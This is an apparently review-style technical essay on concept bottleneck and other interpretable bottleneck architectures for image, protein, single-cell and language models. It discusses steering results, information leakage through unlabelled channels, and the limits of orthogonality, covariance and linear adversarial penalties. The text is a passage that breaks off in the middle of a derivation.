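*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a concept layer that fits into three types of image generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random numbers into an image and learns to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short, partly random code and learns to rebuild the image from that code. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little at each of many steps.

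The part of the generator before the concept layer computes a hidden vector h. The concept layer uses h to compute an embedding wᵢ for each concept i, as some classifiers do. It forms wᵢ by mixing a "present" vector and an "absent" vector in proportion to ĉᵢ, the predicted probability that the concept is present. Ismail and colleagues add an unlabeled vector, wₖ₊₁, to the k concept embeddings. The rest of the generator receives all k + 1 vectors and produces the image. A user can turn a concept on by setting its ĉᵢ to 1.

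In the GAN, the layer's output is the generator's entire input, and in the VAE the layer comes first in the part that rebuilds the image. All the information in these two designs therefore passes through the layer, although much of it does so in the unlabelled vector. In the diffusion version, the layer sits in the middle of a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. A standard U-Net copies some detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, bypassing the layer. Each step also starts from the partly cleaned image, where a smile may already be visible.

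Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L_task + α L_con + β L_orth

The task loss is the usual one for the type of generator, and the concept loss pushes each ĉᵢ towards its label. The orthogonality loss is the average of |cos(wᵢ, wₖ₊₁)| over the concepts. This absolute cosine is 0 when the two vectors are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line, so the loss pushes the unlabelled vector to be at right angles to every concept vector.

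It is meant to keep the unlabelled vector from duplicating the concepts. The layer computes both from h, so the unlabelled vector could contain any information that the concept variables do, and the task loss does not favour using one over the other.

### Steering and image quality

Ismail and colleagues measured steering with classifiers trained on real images to detect each concept, with at least 98% accuracy. For each concept, they generated images until they had 1,000 in which the classifier did not detect it. They then turned the concept on, generated the images again and counted how many now showed it. The comparison models were standard generators that take the desired labels as an extra input or use them to guide generation. The table gives the average success rate over all concepts.

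| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 5.4% | 8.7% | 2.9% |
| GAN with auxiliary classifier | 18.5% | 9.2% | 1.2% |
| **GAN with concept layer** | 21.3% | 25.6% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 2.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Diffusion, classifier guidance | 2.1% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| **Diffusion with concept layer** | 14.8% | 13.8% | 12.6% |
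| Conditional VAE | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| **VAE with concept layer** | 10.7% | 16.3% | 15.5% |

The concept layer improved steering in every comparison, and its advantage over the other GANs was largest with 40 concepts. But even in the best case, turning a concept on failed about three times in four. Success varied widely between concepts. Turning on "male" worked for 53.7% of the concept-layer GAN's images, against 9.3% for the GAN with an auxiliary classifier. For "mouth open", the concept-layer GAN did worse, at 8.2% against 13.5%. It also did worse when Ismail and colleagues set five concepts at once, at 36.0% against 55.0%.

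Ismail and colleagues set "male" and "smiling" in 50 random samples from the VAE, checked the images by eye, and judged that they matched the settings 87% of the time. In the classifier test, turning on the same two concepts in the VAE had worked for only 14.3% and 19.4% of images. Part of the gap could be because the classifier test excluded images that already had the concept, while some of the 50 random samples may have matched before anyone changed them.

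The layer hardly affected image quality. Ismail and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented by a standard image network. Lower scores are better. On faces, StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, scored 9.0 without the layer and 9.1 with it. The diffusion model went from 9.1 to 9.3 and the VAE from 8.4 to 8.2. The concepts alone cannot specify a face, so other information must have passed through the layer or, in the diffusion model, around it. Good image quality is therefore not evidence that the output depends on the concepts.

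Ismail and colleagues also removed parts of the GAN design one at a time, using the eight face concepts. Steering success fell from 25.6% to 11.0% without the concept loss and to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss. Without the unlabelled vector, it fell to 16.5% and the FID rose to 44.1. Removing this vector probably hurt steering because the concept vectors then had to encode the rest of the face as well, so switching on a concept also disturbed other features.

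Ismail and colleagues also suggest that the concepts with the highest probabilities matter most to a generated image. But a generator that used the unlabelled vector to produce smiles could also give "smiling" a probability of 0.99, so changing a concept's value is a better test of whether it affects the image. The researchers swapped the training labels for the painters Vincent van Gogh and Thomas Kinkade. Turning on "Thomas Kinkade" then produced images in Van Gogh's style, which showed that the output depended on the variable and revealed the faulty label.

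### Why right angles do not separate information

The orthogonality loss improved steering, but it can be zero even when the unlabelled vector contains all the information about a concept. Let c be 1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other, with both equally common. Suppose the concept vector is (c, 0) and the unlabelled vector is (0, c). Their dot product is c·0 + 0·c = 0 for every face, so the loss is zero. But the second number of the unlabelled vector shows whether the face is smiling, so I(U;C) is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no concept.

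A generator that draws the mouth from the unlabelled vector can reproduce every training image correctly and have the same three losses as a generator that uses the concept vector. The difference appears only when someone flips the concept. The vectors then become (−c, 0) and (0, c), and the generator that relies on the unlabelled vector draws the same mouth as before.

The orthogonality loss can also penalise vectors that share no information, because it compares directions within a single image, while independence depends on how two quantities vary together across many images. For example, if each vector is a single number, independently 1 or −1, knowing one doesn't help predict the other, but the two always lie along the same line, so the loss is at its maximum. Testing whether the unlabelled channel is free of a concept requires trying to predict the concept from it.

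### A linear map from concepts to amino acids

Proteins are chains built from twenty common kinds of amino acid. A masked protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built models of this type with a concept layer, ranging from 24 million to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team tested control on only 14 of the layer's 718 concepts, the ones that a program can compute from the sequence alone.

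The image generators have a deep network after the concept layer, but the protein model has a single linear map. Leaving out constants, we can write the logit for amino acid a at hidden position t as

logitₐ(t) = Σⱼ Wₐⱼ cⱼ + Vₐ · uₜ

Here cⱼ is the value of concept j, uₜ is the unlabelled vector at that position, and W and V are learned weights. Raising concept j by 0.5 changes the logit by 0.5 Wₐⱼ, so a biologist can read from W which amino acids each concept favours. This makes the concepts' direct contribution much easier to check than in an image generator.

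The concepts in this formula describe the protein as a whole, so they add the same amount to an amino acid's logit at every hidden position. Any difference between the model's predictions at position 10 and position 50 must come from the unlabelled vectors, whose contribution a person can measure but not interpret.

Training is independent, so the linear map learns from the true concept values. This encourages the model to use the concepts, unlike the training of the image generators. For example, if one concept is the protein's net electric charge, the whole protein has a charge of +3, and the visible amino acids have a total charge of +2, then a single hidden amino acid must have a charge of +1. The true concept value makes it possible to infer this, but the unlabelled vector does not, because it comes from the visible amino acids. A user who later raises the charge setting pushes the hidden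 positions towards positively charged amino acids.

Interventions changed the targeted properties about three times as much as the baseline methods did, but larger models were no easier to control than smaller ones. The team measured prediction quality by perplexity. A model that always spread its probability evenly over five amino acids, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 5. The concept-layer models' perplexity was close to that of ordinary protein models, though results in individual comparisons were mixed.

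The team also used the model to redesign siltuximab, an antibody drug, and it came second to LaMBO-2, a method made for optimising proteins. The redesign was entirely computational, so it did not show how the new antibodies would behave in a laboratory. Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues kept the orthogonality loss but acknowledge that it only encourages separation and does not guarantee it, so information about the concepts can remain in the unlabelled part.

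### Editing single cells

Biologists can measure the activity of a cell's genes only once, so they cannot observe the same cell both with and without a drug. A generator with a concept layer can predict the missing measurement. It encodes an untreated cell, sets the concept "treated" to 1, keeps the unlabelled variables unchanged and generates the cell again. If the unlabelled variables also encode that the cell was untreated, the prediction will be wrong.

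*Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapted the VAE version for this purpose. Each concept became a single number instead of a mixture of two vectors, and every layer of the decoder, the part that generates the cell, received the concepts again. The paper replaced the orthogonality loss with a penalty on covariance, which measures linear association across many cells. This penalty would catch the (c, 0) and (0, c) example because the two copies of c rise and fall together.

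They tested combinations of these changes on human immune cells treated with interferon beta, a signalling protein. For each of 14 cell subtypes, they withheld the treated cells from training and predicted them from untreated ones. The score is the distance between the predicted and real treated cells, divided by the distance from the real treated cells to the most similar group in the training data. A score below 1 means the prediction was closer to the real treated cells than that group was. The table gives the average over the subtypes.

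| Form of each concept | Concepts given to every decoder layer | No penalty | Orthogonality loss | Covariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | No | 4.04 | 2.27 | 0.56 |
| Single number | Yes | 3.68 | 3.78 | 0.60 |
| Two vectors | No | 3.58 | 3.21 | 3.31 |
| Two vectors | Yes | 4.25 | 4.36 | 5.67 |

The orthogonality loss clearly helped in only one of the four designs. The covariance penalty made a large difference only when each concept was a single number. With two vectors per concept, no version averaged below 3, which is consistent with the concern that the vectors carry much information besides the concept. Andersson and colleagues conclude that the decoder needs the concepts at every layer, but on these data the average was slightly better without them.

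They also used a linear classifier to detect the treatment from the unlabelled variables. Its AUC was 0.558, where 0.5 is chance. When they trained the model without a treatment concept, so that the unlabelled variables had to carry the information, the AUC was 0.999. In another test, they turned on the treatment concept in untreated cells, and a separate classifier's average score for "treated" rose from at most 0.022 to 1.000 in all six cell types shown. The scores for cell type changed by less than 0.05.

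Andersson and colleagues prove that the edits approach the right average answer given enough data, but the proof assumes that the unlabelled factors are independent of the concepts in nature. This is plausible for a drug that experimenters choose to apply, but less so for faces. If "beard" is not on the concept list, an unlabelled vector that records a beard also contains a lot of information about "male". A penalty that removed this dependence would have to discard the beard information or move it into the "male" variable, where it would be leakage.

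The linear classifier, like the covariance penalty, can also miss information about the treatment. Suppose an unlabelled number is 1 or −1 in untreated cells and 3 or −3 in treated ones, with both signs equally common. Its average is zero in both groups, so its covariance with the treatment is zero, even though its absolute value is enough to identify every treated cell.

In *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested a realistic version of this case. They simulated 240,000 gut cells from 150 donors and trained models to predict what a donor's cells would look like in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. The unlabelled variables had to preserve the donor's identity. In one simulation, being in the ileum shifted gene activity by the same amount for every donor. In the other, each donor's activity in 150 genes differed from the average in a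 characteristic way, and being in the ileum tripled that difference.

They scored the predictions on 20 donors who were not in the training data. A score below 1 means the edited cells were closer to the donor's own ileum cells than a pool of other donors' ileum cells was. With the covariance penalty, the median score was between 0.06 and 0.09 in the first simulation but between 1.09 and 1.30 in the second, whatever the penalty's strength. In the second simulation, the edits moved cells towards a generic ileum cell rather than towards the donor's own.

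Traeuble and colleagues then added a second penalty, the normalised Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. It measures whether cells with similar concepts also tend to have similar unlabelled variables, so it can detect nonlinear associations. In the second simulation, the score fell to 0.15 at the lowest strength and 0.21 at the next, but rose to 2.16 at the highest because the model made large edits that did not resemble real cells.

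Using real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, they edited stem cells from the rectum to look like those from the ileum. With the covariance penalty alone, the model left the rectal cells almost unchanged. Its score of 0.95 would still count as a success, but the unedited cells were already the closest group in the training data. With both penalties at a higher strength, the score was 0.41.

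They detected the problem using the edit ratio, which is how much the decoder's output changes, relative to its original size, when someone flips the concept and holds the unlabelled variables fixed. The ratio was 0.04 with the covariance penalty alone and 0.67 with both penalties. A ratio near zero means that the decoder rebuilds the cell from the unlabelled variables and largely ignores the concept. However, no single threshold works everywhere, because a successful model in the simulations had a ratio of only 0.05. The results come from one training run per setting, one simulator and one group of patients. The best penalty strength also differed, at 0.5 for the simulated cells and 10 for the real ones.

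## Concept bottleneck layers added to pretrained language models

Training a large language model from scratch is expensive, so a concept layer is more practical if developers can add it to an existing model. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CB-LLM, which has one version for classifying text and another for generating it. In the classifier, the input can affect the prediction only through the concept layer. The text generator also has an unlabelled channel, for the same reason that image generators need one.

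### Concept labels without human labelling

Koh and colleagues needed people to label every training example with its concepts, but CB-LLM produces the labels automatically. ChatGPT first lists concepts typical of each class, working from four human-written examples. The list for negative business reviews includes "overpriced" and "unattractive store layout". Sun and colleagues made these lists for four datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST2), business reviews (Yelp), news stories on four topics (AG News) and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia). Each dataset has between 208 and 476 concepts.

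The next step scores how well each concept fits each text. A sentence embedding model turns both into vectors, giving similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The score is the dot product of the two vectors. Scoring the largest datasets this way took about 1.6 hours. Asking a language model about every pair of concept and text in DBpedia would have taken 267 million queries.

These scores are rough, so Sun and colleagues adjust them with a step called automatic concept correction. If Sⱼ is a text's score for concept j, the corrected score is

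Sⱼ′ = Sⱼ if Sⱼ > 0 and concept j is on the list for the text's true class; otherwise 0

The language model and the new concept layer then learn together to reproduce the corrected scores. The model sets the concept neurons' negative activations to zero, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the resulting values. A penalty pushes most of the linear layer's weights to zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts.

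| Classifier | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuned model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

All three classifiers in the table start from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. With correction, CB-LLM was about as accurate as the ordinary model. It fell short by at most 1.9 percentage points when Sun and colleagues started from GPT-2, and by at most 0.8 points when they started from Gemma 2 2B.

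Correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, which Sun and colleagues attribute to better concept labels. But the correction uses each text's true class to edit those labels. If a positive review complains about prices, its score for "overpriced" is set to zero, so the neuron for that concept is trained to respond to high prices only in negative reviews. Any concept with a corrected score above zero also reveals the class. Part of the gain may therefore come from concept neurons that act as class detectors. The usual leakage estimate would not detect this if it treated the corrected scores as the true concepts, because those scores already determine the class.

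CB-LLM also shares a training objective with the label-free image model that stayed almost as accurate when Park shuffled its concept labels. Park attributes this to class information in the model's continuous concept scores. CB-LLM passes continuous scores to its linear layer too, and Sun and colleagues don't report a shuffling test.

### Human ratings and the effect of removing concepts

Sun and colleagues ran two tests of the explanations with crowd workers, and three workers answered each question. In the first, workers rated from 1 to 5 how well a neuron's concept matched the texts that activated it most strongly. CB-LLM averaged 4.12. A comparison model, which combined two earlier methods and used a language model to label 1,000 texts per dataset, averaged 2.75. In the second test, workers compared the two models' explanations of the same prediction, each a list of the concepts that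 contributed most to it, and preferred CB-LLM's more often.

On film reviews, both models scored only 3.47 in the first test. One of CB-LLM's neurons for these reviews is labeled "great chemistry between actors", but three of its five top texts praise a single actor, so it seems to detect praise for acting in general.

Sun and colleagues call these tests of faithfulness, which usually means how well an explanation matches what the model computed. The workers could judge only whether the explanations made sense. A concept's contribution to a class is its activation multiplied by its weight, so the list is accurate for the linear layer by construction. But a neuron may not measure the concept it is named after, and the first test checked this only for the texts that activated the neuron most.

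Removing concepts gives more direct evidence. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) retrained CB-LLM on AG News and set the concepts that contributed most to each prediction to zero. This lowered the probability of the predicted class by about 31 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the same number of randomly chosen concepts. Some concepts had to matter because the classifier predicts only from concepts, but the result shows that the contribution scores identify which ones.

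Sun and colleagues removed the "overpriced" neuron from the Yelp classifier, and 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about high prices. The other 21% may be misclassifications by that model, or the neuron may partly detect negative reviews in general. It would help to know what share of all negative reviews mention high prices, because the 79% is impressive only if that share is much lower.

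### Concept neurons beside unlabelled neurons

The text generator starts from Llama 3 8B. At each token, the model's hidden state feeds two parallel layers, one with a neuron for each concept and the other with unlabelled neurons. A single linear layer then turns both layers' outputs into logits, much as in the protein model.

Sun and colleagues used only the datasets' class labels as the generator's concepts, although the scoring method could supply hundreds here too. This gives two concepts each for SST2 and Yelp, four for AG News and 14 for DBpedia. Knowing which of 14 labels applies gives at most 3.8 bits of information about a text, so most of what determines the next word has to pass through the unlabelled neurons. Those neurons can also carry the label itself, in which case the generator doesn't need the concept neurons.

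Sun and colleagues try to prevent this with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system learn from opposing objectives. The full loss is

L = L_c + L_t + L_d + L_e + λR

The concept loss L_c trains the concept neurons to predict the label, and L_t is the usual next-token prediction loss. R penalises the weights from the concept neurons to the vocabulary, so that each concept affects few tokens. R does not penalise the unlabelled neurons' weights, so on its own it favours predicting tokens through those neurons, bypassing the concept neurons.

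The other two losses involve an extra linear classifier, the adversary, which receives only the unlabelled neurons. The detection loss L_d trains the adversary to predict the label from them. The loss L_e = Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the adversary gives to label k, trains the unlabelled layer and the language model beneath it. L_e is the negative of the entropy, so it is lowest when the adversary gives every label the same probability. With two labels and base-2 logarithms, it is −0.47 if the adversary gives one label 90% and −1 if it gives each label 50%.

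The unlabelled layer and the adversary both have to keep learning, because if the adversary stayed fixed, the layer could store the label in a form that the adversary could not detect. The layer also has to be trained to make the adversary's predictions evenly split rather than wrong, because with two labels, the right one could be inferred from an adversary that was always wrong. After training, Sun and colleagues discard the adversary.

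### Results with and without the adversary

To test steering, Sun and colleagues set the neuron for the desired label to 100 and the others to 0. The model then generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and a separate classifier checked whether the text matched the label. The table adds the success rate expected by chance. Perplexity here measures how well the original Llama 3 predicts the generated text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

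| Measure | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by chance | 50% | 50% | 25% | 7% |
| Steering without adversary | 57% | 69% | 52% | 21% |
| Steering with adversary | 82% | 95% | 85% | 76% |
| Perplexity without adversary | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity with adversary | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned model | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

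Steering the concept neurons closed only 14% to 38% of the gap between chance and perfect success without the adversary, compared with 64% to 90% with it. A generator that has an alternative to the concept neurons therefore uses them only weakly, even though L_c makes them accurate.

This problem did not show up in the accuracy of the concept neurons. With the adversary, the most active neuron matched the text's label for 94.4% to 99.2% of texts, close to the accuracy of a Llama 3 model fine-tuned as a classifier. Without the adversary, the figures differed by less than half a percentage point.

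The steering tests succeeded under favourable conditions. If a token's weight from a concept neuron is 0.02, setting the neuron to 100 adds 2 to the token's logit and multiplies its odds by about 7, while an activation of 5 would multiply them by only 1.1. Success at 100 therefore doesn't show that the neuron has much influence at its normal values. The test also has no prompt that pulls the text towards another topic, and once the first few words are about sport, an ordinary language model would tend to stay on that topic.

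The adversary hardly affected perplexity on three datasets but nearly doubled it on SST2. Sun and colleagues regard small differences as unimportant, because perplexity can reach about 500 when text is not fluent. Still, the ordinary model had lower perplexity in 10 of the 12 comparisons they made with Llama 3, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Bland, repetitive text can also score well on this kind of perplexity. Sun and colleagues did not report how well each model predicts unseen human text, which would be a fairer measure of any harm to performance.

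Steering succeeded between 62% and 93% of the time with the other two base models. Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with two neurons that classify the user's request as harmless or harmful and two that make the response harmless or toxic. It classified 99.96% of requests correctly, and its responses followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. Because different neurons control the response, correctly classifying a request as harmful does not guarantee a safe response.

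### What a linear adversary cannot detect

The adversary is a linear classifier, like the one used to test the single-cell model, so it can miss information in the same way. Suppose two unlabelled neurons, u₁ and u₂, each take the value 1 or −1. They have the same sign in positive reviews and opposite signs in negative ones, and all four combinations are equally common. No weighted sum of them separates positive from negative reviews, so the adversary does best by giving each label a probability of 50%. The loss L_e is then at its minimum, even though the two neurons together determine the label.

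The generator's output layer is also linear, but it can still use this information because it chooses among many words instead of two labels. Let the logits be u₁ + u₂ for "great", −u₁ − u₂ for "superb", u₁ − u₂ for "awful" and u₂ − u₁ for "dreadful". If both neurons are 1, "great" has a logit of 2 and no other word is above 0. For each of the four combinations of neuron values, the word with the highest logit has the right sentiment, and larger weights make that choice nearly certain. The generator can then ignore the sentiment neurons even though the adversary detects nothing.

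Research on removing concepts from trained models supports this concern. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that linear removal methods offer guarantees only against linear classifiers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) shows that a suitable classifier can still partly recover attributes after removal with nonlinear adversaries. Training a nonlinear classifier on CB-LLM's unlabelled neurons would better show how much concept information they retain.

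Removing all concept information from the unlabelled neurons would probably damage the text, because the details needed to generate it also reveal the concepts. For example, information that points to the word "goalkeeper" also reveals that the topic is sport. With only four news topics as concepts, the labelled neurons can't hold that detail. A longer list of concepts could move more of it into labelled neurons, so coarse concepts limit how strict the adversary can be.

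### More concepts and newer models

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, reran the published CB-LLM generator for Yelp and reproduced its steering score of 95%. They also found that the classifier used to judge the text tends to label degraded text as positive. As a result, another model scored 91.6% with garbled output that had a perplexity of 432. CB-LLM's Yelp text had a perplexity of 13, so this flaw probably doesn't explain its score. If the SST2 judge has the same flaw, the 82% success rate on SST2 is less certain.

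Bing and Shao's own design controls four attributes of a review at once: sentiment, the writer's gender as labelled in the dataset, type of food and verb tense. It represents each attribute with 32 numbers instead of one neuron, and these numbers adjust every layer of a pretrained generator. The generator also reads the preceding text directly, so the attributes are an additional input, not a bottleneck that all information must pass through. With LLaMA 3.2 1B, the text matched an average of 76.1% of the requested attributes for a combination absent from training, compared with about 42.5% by chance. The average was 69.5% when half of all combinations were absent from training.

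Bing and Shao found that results depend heavily on how the attribute numbers are set. One method adjusts the numbers until the model's own classifiers detect the desired attributes in them, but the generated text was often garbled and matched the request no better than chance. These numbers were three to seven times further from the training values than numbers that worked. Bing and Shao had more success with a small network that predicts the average numbers for the requested labels. Numbers that the classifiers read correctly can therefore fail to control the output if they are unlike anything the generator was trained on.

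The attribute numbers also carried information beyond their labels. With GPT-2 Medium, their standard deviation was 0.43 among reviews with identical labels, compared with 0.33 among the averages for different label combinations.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of controls in *Steerable by Design*. They trained a new model with 844 described features instead of converting an existing model.

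Ranjbar and colleagues removed one verb from each sentence and had a version of the language model Qwen predict it from 768 bottleneck values alone. Its top prediction was correct 50.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a matched model without the bottleneck. The correct verb was among its top ten predictions 80.9% of the time, compared with 86.8%. The drop in accuracy came from verbs with their own meaning, while the bottleneck model did slightly better on auxiliary verbs such as "was". The drop was modest for a single word, but training gave the 768 values no human meanings, so the experiment does not show that labelled concepts could carry the same information.

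## Language models with unlabelled bottleneck variables

CB-LLM's concept neurons were named before training, but the names covered so little of the text that most of the information had to pass through unlabelled neurons beside them. Designers can instead restrict the computation first, train the model, and then try to work out what its variables mean. Nobody has to list concepts or label text, and the variables can represent things that a list would have missed. But a name given after training is only a hypothesis, and testing it requires intervening on the variable to see whether it does what the name suggests.

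### Replacing hidden vectors with entries from a table

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added learned tables of vectors to existing language models. Each table, or codebook, typically holds 10,000 vectors called codes. When a component of the network outputs a vector a, the codebook layer measures the cosine similarity between a and every code. It then discards a and passes on the sum of the k most similar codes:

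a → c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

A code is either on or off, and it adds exactly zero when off. Codes therefore can't carry important information in many small activations that look like noise, as ordinary neurons can.

Tamkin and colleagues trained the whole model further, using the usual next-token loss and a second loss that keeps the codes close to the vectors they replace. They needed to train more than the codebooks, because training the codebooks alone gave 31% next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text, compared with about 46% for full training. Anyone studying the codes is therefore studying a new model rather than the original.

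A choice of 8 codes from 10,000 conveys at most 91 bits, and a choice of 100 conveys at most 804, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits. Tamkin and colleagues call the codebooks tight bottlenecks for this reason, but the network has many of them. Their main model has 410 million parameters and 24 layers, each with 16 attention heads (parts of the attention module that work in parallel), and every head has its own codebook. Information can move between token positions only through attention, so whatever a prediction takes from earlier tokens has to pass through the codes. But at 91 bits each, the 384 heads can together carry 34,944 bits to a single position, more than twice what the model's entire context can contain (1,024 tokens at no more than 16 bits each, or about 16,400 bits).

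Information about the current token can also bypass the codes, because the codebooks restrict only what the attention heads add to the running sum, not the sum itself. When Tamkin and colleagues put the codebooks on the MLP modules instead, attention was unrestricted, so information from earlier tokens could bypass the codes entirely.

| Model, tested on Wikipedia text | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
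|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 410M, 64 codes per attention head | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, 8 codes per attention head | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, 100 codes per MLP module | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

Limiting each head to eight codes hurt performance about as much as shrinking the model from 410 to 160 million parameters. It also cut generation speed by half, or by more than two thirds without a fast search for the nearest codes.

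Tamkin and colleagues found codes for a topic by looking for ones active on more than half the tokens of some passage, then reading the passages and keeping the codes with a clear theme. They found 18 codes for football. Without intervention, the model mentioned football in 7.5% of its texts. When they switched on the football codes, each in place of the least similar code in its head, the share rose to 47.5%. When they instead changed only 8 of the 384 heads, filling all eight places in each with copies of a football code, it rose to 95%.

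These results show that the codes affect the output, though the 95% figure warrants some caution. In normal operation a head never uses the same code eight times, so the intervention puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. The test also counted a text as about football if it contained a word such as "player" or "league".

A smaller experiment tested the codes against known answers, using a network with layers of only 128 neurons trained on sequences of digits from a machine with 100 possible states. When a code assigned to a state was active, the machine was in that state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another in all the MLP layers moved the predictions almost completely to the new state. Replacing them in only one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, because other layers stored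 the same information.

The network in that experiment used one code at a time, which made its codes easy to read but hurt its performance. Of the transitions it generated, 63.7% were valid, compared with 96.8% for a network without codebooks. With 128 codes at a time, the share rose to 95.8%. Even with one code at a time, some codes in the upper layers stood for several states with similar continuations. Codes in the language models could also be misleading about where a concept occurs. One code for fighting was active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" next to it.

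### Adding up fixed word senses

A codebook model still has many layers of computation between a code and the output, so a person cannot calculate a code's effect without running the network. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, designed a model in which the last steps are simple enough to calculate by hand. It learns 16 vectors for each token in its vocabulary, called sense vectors, and these stay the same in every text. To predict what follows position i, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far, with different weights:

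oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

logits = Eᵀoᵢ

C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector ℓ of the token at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is its non-negative weight. The fixed matrix E turns the weighted sum of sense vectors into logits. Multiplying a single sense vector by Eᵀ shows which words' logits it raises. One sense of "science" raises the logit of "fiction" and another raises that of "settled", so the senses capture different ways the word helps predict other words rather than its dictionary meanings.

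Suppose a sense vector for "nurse" adds 3 to the logit of "she" at full weight, and its weight in some sentence is 0.4. It then contributes exactly 1.2 to the logit, and halving the vector lowers the logit by exactly 0.6, which is more precise attribution than most designs offer.

The weights are much harder to explain. An ordinary transformer computes them from the whole text, and the design doesn't limit what can influence them. All output passes through the weighted sum, but the weights can carry unlabelled information into it. If "not" appears in a sentence, for example, the transformer can shift weight from one sense of a later word to another. A reader can see which senses contributed, but not that the negation was the reason. With 512 tokens of context, each prediction has 8,192 weights. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex weighting network could treat the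 sense vectors as arbitrary building blocks.

The largest Backpack tested matched an ordinary transformer's perplexity on web text (20.1 against 20.2), but it had 170 million parameters because its weighting network alone was the same size as the 124-million-parameter transformer. The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of long passages (37.5% against 34.9%) and worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). In shorter training runs of a smaller model, increasing the number of senses per token from one to 16 lowered perplexity from 38.6 to 26.0.

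Hewitt and colleagues inspected the vectors and noticed that sense 10 of many job titles favoured the pronoun that fits the gender stereotype. They tested prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other. An unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack averaged 4.34, and setting sense 10 of the job title to zero reduced this to 2.88. Tuning how much of the sense to remove for each job reduced it further, to 2.16. In the ordinary transformer, removing an estimated gender direction from the job title's starting vector only reduced the score from 7.02 to 6.72.

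The edit applies to every sentence without retraining, as intended. But the remaining bias shows that gender information also affects the choice of pronoun in other ways, such as through the job title's other senses. Hewitt and colleagues don't regard the architecture as inherently interpretable, and they left open whether it would work at larger sizes. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the same equations to Chinese characters.

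### Why a text generator ignores a latent variable

Codes and sense weights are calculated from the text so far. A latent variable can instead represent a choice that the text doesn't settle. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. An ordinary language model picks words one at a time, with no separate step for choosing the sentiment, and the early words make the rest of the review lean towards praise or criticism. A model with a latent variable z could set the sentiment first and then write to match. Such a variable would be convenient to monitor, but the standard way of training it does little to make the generator use it.

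That training method is the variational autoencoder, which the concept-layer image generators also used. During training, an encoder reads the complete text x and produces a distribution q(z|x) over values of the latent variable. A decoder then predicts the text from a sampled z. When the model generates new text, there is nothing to encode, so z comes from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior. The training loss has two terms:

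L = E[−log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the decoder's prediction loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the encoder's distribution equals the prior and grows as the two become more different. Without this penalty, the encoder could copy the whole text into z, and the decoder would be useless on its own.

Let D be the average of the first term over all training texts and R the average of the second. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, show that

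D ≥ H(X) − I(X;Z) and R ≥ I(X;Z), so D + R ≥ H(X).

Each bit of information that z carries about the text lowers the prediction loss D by at most one bit and raises the penalty R by at least one bit, so using z cannot reduce their sum. A flexible enough decoder that predicts each token from the previous ones, as most modern language models do, can reach D = H(X), the entropy of the text, without z. The encoder then returns the prior for every text, so R is zero and the sum is H(X), the lowest possible value.

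In practice, a model that uses z usually does slightly worse than break even. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, rewrite the same loss as

L = −log p(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

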